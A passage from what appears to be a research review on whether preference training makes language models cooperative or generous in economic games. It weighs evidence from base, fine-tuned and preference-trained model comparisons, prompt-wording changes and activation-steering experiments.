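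The fit also assumes that the model expects the partner to follow the stated rule. A model may keep its tokens because it doubts that the partner will copy its contribution, and the fit may record this as shorter planning or less altruism. This risk would be greater with real opponents, whose behavior the researchers would also have to model. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating objectives and errors together may not separate them uniquely.

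## Whether preference training is the source of the generosity

Araujo and Uhlig suspected that preference training makes language models generous. This explanation depends on three premises. Raters must prefer considerate answers, so that training rewards those answers. Training must then give the model a general concern for other players' payoffs, not only a considerate manner. And this concern must drive the model's choices in games. Any of these premises could fail while the others hold. For example, a model could learn to sound kind without valuing the recipient's money.

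### What raters would have to reward

When preference training includes a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model, there is a formula for the best possible result. If the fine-tuned model gives reply y with probability p(y), and the reward for that reply is r(y), the ideal trained model gives it with a probability proportional to

p(y) × exp(r(y)/γ),

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a fine-tuned model keeps all $10 in 80% of dictator games and gives $5 in the other 20%. If the even split earns one more point of reward and γ is 0.5, the odds of an even split rise by a factor of about 7.4. The model then gives $5 in 65% of games, so a modest preference among raters could have a large effect.

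The formula resembles the logit rule, but it assigns rewards to replies rather than outcomes. The recipient's money affects the reward only if it influences the raters' choices or the network's predictions of those choices. Rewarding the word "fair" could increase gifts as much as rewarding the recipient's gain.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, assume without testing that raters approve of answers that are cooperative, fair and socially appropriate. A researcher could test this by having the reward model score pairs of replies that differ only in the size of the gift, then repeating the test with gifts that are worth nothing to the recipient. If the reward model still scored the larger gift higher, it would be rewarding the appearance of generosity.

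### Whether training can instil a preference

The second premise is true only if training creates a preference that extends beyond the examples used. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested this with survey opinions. They chose questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They reworded some of the questions in 25 ways and built 11 training sets, in which the share of answers from one group ranged from none to all.

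They then trained three base models on these sets. Every model began with supervised fine-tuning. Some went on to direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, or to GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares the rewards of several sampled answers.

On questions covered in training, the models became more one-sided than their training data. On other questions that divided the same two groups, they shifted in the same direction but by less, and the shift stopped growing once one group supplied about 70% of the answers. Training can therefore instil a preference that carries over to new questions, but it would have to generalize much further to get from polite answers about holiday plans to gifts in a dictator game.

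The study also shows why it is hard to tell which training stage produced a preference. When a model already favored one group, more supervised fine-tuning on balanced data removed the preference, but DPO on balanced data left it largely in place. Models trained on another model's answers picked up its preferences, even when none of the answers were to opinion questions. The generosity of a preference-trained model could therefore come from earlier demonstrations or from another model's answers.

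Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to train economic preferences directly, towards either a selfish objective or one that also gives weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The models' choices moved in the intended direction.

These experiments show that training can instil preferences when researchers design it to. To find out whether ordinary preference training instilled concern for others, we need to compare released models with the versions that preceded them.

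### Seven model families at three stages

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for seven families of open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each family has a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning and a version after further training. The further training was DPO in four families and RLHF in two. In the seventh, DeepSeekMath, it was reinforcement learning on mathematics, so "preference-trained" fits that model poorly.

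Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds. They could see either the last 2 or the last 40 rounds, and the prompt gave a 99% probability of another round. The table shows average cooperation when 40 rounds were visible. In each cell, the first number is for the payoffs most favorable to cooperation and the second is for the least favorable.

| Game | Base | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained |
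|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 59.8% → 57.2% | 43.2% → 33.7% | 42.2% → 31.4% |
| Shared resource | 68.0% → 65.6% | 31.4% → 27.1% | 23.6% → 19.5% |
| Donation | 54.3% → 54.3% | 15.9% → 13.4% | 11.7% → 8.7% |
| Volunteer | 80.6% → 70.2% | 51.9% → 42.3% | 46.0% → 33.8% |
| Joint project | 87.2% → 87.3% | 80.8% → 75.0% | 85.2% → 76.4% |

In the shared-resource game, players cooperate by taking less. In the donation game, a player gives up some of their own payoff to benefit each of two others. In the volunteer game, one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone. In the joint project, players who join earn more than they would from the safe alternative if enough others join, and nothing otherwise.

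In all five games, base models cooperated more on average than the models fine-tuned from them. We would expect the opposite if preference training were the source of cooperation. Most of the drop occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning. In the public goods game, later training changed average contributions by less than one percentage point.

Longer histories also reduced cooperation more in the trained models. Across these five games and a trust game, showing models 40 past rounds instead of 2 lowered average cooperation by about 1 point in base models, 8 in fine-tuned models and 11 in preference-trained ones.

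The repeated-game prompts told models to maximize their long-run points. Base models are worse at following instructions, so part of the difference between training stages may reflect how well each model followed that instruction. This would still not support the claim that preference training instils a strong concern for others, but it makes the base models' cooperation a poor measure of what they value.

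### Whether the base models were choosing at random

The base models' contributions to the public good look like noise at first. As the return fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the loss from contributing one unit tripled from 0.2 to 0.6, but average contributions fell by less than 3 points and stayed fairly close to half. A player choosing at random (a precision of zero) would contribute half the time at every return.

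The results for each family show that the average is misleading. This table averages contributions across the four returns.

| Family | Base | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeekMath | 99% | 36% | 4% |
| Tülu 3 (from Llama 3.1 8B) | 98% | 38% | 30% |
| Zephyr (from Mistral 7B) | 48% | 54% | 89% |
| InternLM2 | 37% | 39% | 46% |
| Nemotron-Cascade (from Qwen3 8B) | 16% | 53% | 41% |
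| OLMo 3 | 10% | 7% | 13% |

Three of the base models almost always contributed and two rarely did. If they had all chosen at random, each would have contributed about half the time. The base models' higher cooperation in the volunteer game and the joint project is also evidence against uniform random choice.

The average decline after training comes entirely from the three families whose base models contributed almost every time. In the other four, the preference-trained model contributed more than its base model. Preference training may therefore have increased contributions in some families, most clearly in Zephyr, where they rose from 54% after fine-tuning to 89% after preference training.

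Mistral's base model is the model most likely to be choosing at random. It cooperated about half the time in the public goods, donation and volunteer games, whatever the payoffs, but it joined the joint project in 72 to 75% of decisions. InternLM2's base model cooperated in 35 to 46% of decisions in all five games. Both models' choices hardly depended on the payoffs, as we would expect at low precision, but a partial habit of choosing one label would produce the same pattern.

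The base models that almost always contributed are no better evidence of concern for others. SmolLM2's base model cooperated in at least about 99% of decisions in each of the five games, with no visible response to costs or benefits. In a sixth game, the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim an amount of money. Both receive the lower amount, plus a bonus for the player who claimed less and minus a penalty for the player who claimed more. A player can earn more by undercutting the other, but both earn more if they both claim a lot. The SmolLM2 base model's claims averaged only 4% of the way from the lowest possible amount to the highest.

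A player who generally wanted to benefit the pair would not cooperate fully in five games and then claim almost the minimum in the sixth. The model's answers are too consistent to be random, but they could come from a habit that ignores the payoffs. For example, a model that always chose the first option would answer this way if the cooperative actions and the lowest claim came first in the prompts. Swapping the order of the options would test this explanation.

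### Responses to costs and benefits

Preference-trained models responded more to the return in the public goods game. Their average contributions resemble those of a selfish player who makes logit errors with λ = 1.4 per unit contributed. In a single round, such a player would contribute 43% of the time at a return of 0.8 and 30% at 0.4. But none of the seven models individually played this way, and their average contributions ranged from 4% to 89%. An altruist would also contribute more at a higher return, because it benefits the other players too.

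The donation game separates these explanations better because the donor's cost stays fixed while the benefit to others changes. When the total benefit fell from 2.4 to 1.1 times the cost, preference-trained models' donations fell only from 11.7% to 8.7%. If we treat the average of these models as a single player who makes logit errors and ignores future rounds, the two rates imply an altruism weight of about 0.09, similar to Goeree and colleagues' estimate for students. The true weight could be lower, because even a selfish player might donate more at the higher benefit to encourage others to do the same. Base models' average donations did not fall. These results show little sign of strong concern for others' gains at any stage of training.

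In another test, models saw the same past rounds but were told either that the current round was the last or that the game would probably continue. In the shared-resource game, being told that it would probably continue increased restraint by 6 points in base models, 14 in fine-tuned models and 25 in preference-trained ones. Much of the trained models' restraint therefore depended on whether they expected more rounds, as a selfish player's would. But preference-trained models planned poorly in the traveler's dilemma. They lowered their claims by 18 points when told the game would probably continue, although a player hoping for high claims in later rounds has reason to raise them.

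### One-shot choices

Gifts and ultimatum offers usually come from one-shot games, so one-shot choices are more relevant to the original claim. In the one-shot public goods game, preference-trained models contributed more often than their fine-tuned predecessors, by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval from the seven model families: about 2 to 15). This is the study's clearest evidence that preference training affects cooperation.

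The effect did not extend to the donation game, where donations fell by an average of 1.7 points. A general concern for others should have raised donations too, since in both games a player pays to benefit others. In the remaining games, differences between the two stages were small compared with the variation between families. The increase in public goods contributions also disappeared in repeated play.

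Liu, Du and colleagues followed Nemotron-Cascade through seven training stages and also reported the base model's one-shot choices. The table averages results across the five games above, using a slightly different set of payoffs.

| Stage | Cooperation, one-shot | Cooperation, repeated with 40 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 55% | 46% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40% | 45% |
| RLHF | 56% | 39% |
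| Instruction-following training | 67% | 53% |
| Mathematics training | 66% | 54% |
| Programming training | 61% | 53% |
| Software-repair training | 62% | 52% |

RLHF raised one-shot cooperation by 16 points, but this only brought it back to the base model's level. The next stage raised it by another 11 points, although it rewarded the model for meeting explicit requirements, such as limits on the form of its answers, regardless of whether the answers were considerate. After this stage, cooperation in repeated play also became less responsive to payoffs, which we would not expect if the model had become more concerned with what others gain. Cooperation can therefore rise without a reward for kindness, though we cannot tell from one model family how common this is.

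### Cooperation that depends on two words

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) tested whether cooperation depends on the names of the actions. They had copies of four instruction-tuned models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as Affonso's standard version. They instructed each model to maximize its own total payoff and told it that mutual defection was the Nash equilibrium.

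The three larger models cooperated in every round of every run when they answered without reasoning. Llama 3 8B almost always defected. The researchers then changed parts of the prompt but kept the incentive structure the same.

| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No mention of the equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
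| Game's name also removed | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs also rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Actions called "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The larger models kept cooperating through every change until the researchers replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", when their cooperation fell to around half. Llama 3 8B responded to a different change in wording, cooperating much more once the researchers stopped naming the prisoner's dilemma in the prompt.

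Neither choice noise nor concern for payoffs explains why the new names changed the models' choices. The larger models' choices never varied under the original names, and renaming does not change how much a player loses by making a mistake or how much the other player gains. An economist who saw only the original game could fit a high altruism weight and a very high precision, but both estimates would fail once the names changed.

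The names could affect play by changing beliefs about what the other player will do, as with the "community game" mentioned earlier. A reciprocal player, or a selfish one who hopes to keep a partner cooperating, might take the word "Cooperate" as a sign that its copy will cooperate, and fifty rounds of mutual cooperation could follow. With neutral labels, the two copies might defect early and keep defecting. Starting both versions of the game with the same history would test this.

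The larger models did respond to their partners, and soon defected too when paired with Llama 3 8B. As with Claude Opus 4.6, a fixed altruism weight cannot explain this. The words seem to start the cooperation, and the partner's choices help determine whether it lasts.

Step-by-step reasoning also reduced cooperation. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos asked for it, Llama 3 70B stopped cooperating altogether. The other two larger models cooperated about 22% and 15% of the time on average, assuming both copies of each model cooperated equally often.

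Even without the familiar words, the models were not competent selfish players. The researchers generated 48 new games with neutral labels, including six social dilemmas. In those six, the three larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time, a range that selfish choice with errors could produce. Across all 48 games, Qwen2.5 72B came close to a Nash equilibrium in 42% and Llama 3 70B in none. Noise therefore explains these models' play in unfamiliar games more plausibly than it explains their perfect cooperation in the named one.

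### What the internal evidence adds

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos examined the internal computations of Llama 3 8B to find out how it chose an action. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer adds to a list of numbers that the last step converts into token probabilities. The logit lens applies that conversion after each layer to show which answer is most probable at that point.

After a history of mutual defection, the instruction-tuned model favored "Defect" through the first 24 of its 32 layers. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 95% near the end before the last layer reduced it to 39%. With neutral labels, this late rise disappeared.

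Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also examined the base version of Llama 3 8B. Its probability of "Cooperate" reached about 99% and stayed high to the end. The cooperative tendency therefore existed before instruction tuning, and later training seems to have restrained it. They suggest that the tendency comes from the cooperative tone of most human writing, but they did not measure this.

This is evidence that preference training did not create the tendency, but only for one small model, whose instruction-tuned version mostly defects. The comparison also used an older set of prompts and measured probabilities instead of running complete games. The larger models cooperated every time after training, but the comparison does not show whether their base versions had the same tendency.

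The paper also claims, against its own results, that the final probabilities in three models match how much they cooperate when they reason. Llama 3 70B had the highest final probability of cooperation, 82%, but it defected almost every time when it reasoned. The paper misreads the model's distance of zero from the equilibrium as full cooperation. The probabilities are a better match for how the models play without reasoning, which makes sense because the researchers measured them before the models had written any reasoning.

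The steering experiments are stronger evidence about what affects the choice. The researchers added different amounts of a direction in the model's internal activity as it processed the prompt. Without steering, the probability of cooperation was 39%. It fell below 1% with a moderate push one way and rose to 97% with a larger push the other way. Larger pushes made the text incoherent. Setting the direction's strength to different values at a single point in the model moved the probability steadily from 0 to about 93% while the text stayed fluent.

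A direction that controls cooperation does not necessarily represent concern for others. In a stag hunt, two players earn 4 each if both choose "Stag" and 3 each if both choose "Hare". A player who chooses "Stag" alone gets nothing. Choosing "Stag" can therefore help the other player and never harms them, but pushing Llama 3 8B in the direction that increased its cooperation in another game made it choose "Hare" more often. The push had no graded effect on choices in either of the other two games tested.

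Three new searches also did not recover the original direction. They produced directions that nearly matched one another but had almost nothing in common with it. Setting their strength in the same way as the original's hardly changed the model's choice.

### Steering altruism in other games

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos cite two other studies. Johnathan Sun and Andrew Zhang increased prosocial play across six games using a direction linked to altruism, and Ji Ma changed dictator gifts using directions linked to demographic traits. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, an adjustment derived from the dictator game also changed ultimatum offers.

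If steering has an effect across several games, that is better evidence of a tendency common to those games than an effect tied to the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". But the tendency could be a habit of favoring equal or socially approved answers, unless steering also makes the model's gifts depend more on how much they benefit the recipient.

Sun and Zhang found it easier to increase altruism than to reduce it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos argue that an upward push strengthens a process that is already active, while a downward push can only suppress it. In their own model, however, a moderate downward push almost eliminated cooperation, whereas an equal upward push raised it only from 39% to 51%.

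Steering also doesn't show when a tendency arose. A model may learn what altruism is from ordinary text, learn to express it from demonstrations, and express it more often after preference training. Applying the same intervention at each stage of training would help separate these possibilities.

### What base models predict about people

If base models are already cooperative, they may have learned to cooperate from text about human behavior. Shapira and colleagues provide indirect evidence by comparing 120 pairs of base and aligned models, where "aligned" means any version with training beyond text prediction. They showed each model the record of a game up to a person's next decision and measured the probability it gave to each choice.

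In games with several rounds, including bargaining, price negotiation and repeated prisoner's dilemmas, the base model's predictions correlated better with people's choices in 213 of 235 comparisons. The advantage remained when both models received the same prompt format. Base models therefore seem to retain more information about how people respond to one another over time, including how they retaliate.

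Aligned models did better than base models in 57 of 71 comparisons on one-shot games. Their predictions were also closer to Nash equilibrium, with an average correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.28 for base models. If alignment simply made models predict more kindness, we would not expect this general movement toward equilibrium, because the equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma is to defect.

Shapira and colleagues call both patterns a "normative bias", meaning that aligned models describe how people should behave. But the term covers two standards that conflict in a prisoner's dilemma, where a fair-minded rater may approve of cooperation but the textbook answer in game theory is to defect. The study's results are more direct evidence of a change toward textbook answers than of a change toward generosity.

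A model may also correctly predict that a person will retaliate, yet cooperate when it plays for itself. Better predictions by base models therefore don't show that base models are more generous, or that the models trained from them have lost information about human behavior. Later training may have changed only which patterns a model expresses in response to a prompt.

### The limits of small open models

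The models that make the most striking offers are mostly missing from these comparisons. No base version of GPT-4o or Claude is publicly available. The models in *COOPSHIFT*'s seven families have at most 8 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for the Llama 3.3 model that offered about $9.17 out of $10. Differences between Anthropic's and OpenAI's recent models suggest that developers' choices affect cooperation, but they don't show which training stage is responsible.

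Model size may matter, since only the smallest of the four models Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested defected under the original prompt. A result about how training affects a small model may therefore not hold for a large one from the same developer. Larger companies also collect different preference data, and some may deliberately reward considerate behavior.

Another limitation is that Liu, Du and colleagues studied social dilemmas and a trust game, while the claim about preference training arose from ultimatum offers. After preference training, a model could contribute less to a public good but give more in a dictator game, where it decides alone and so cannot lose from a partner's defection.

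A direct test would ask one large model to divide money with a passive recipient at all three stages of training. The prompts would vary the value of each gift to the recipient, its cost to the model, and the names and order of the options. If preference training instilled concern for others, the model's giving should depend more strongly on the recipient's benefit after that stage, whatever the options are called.
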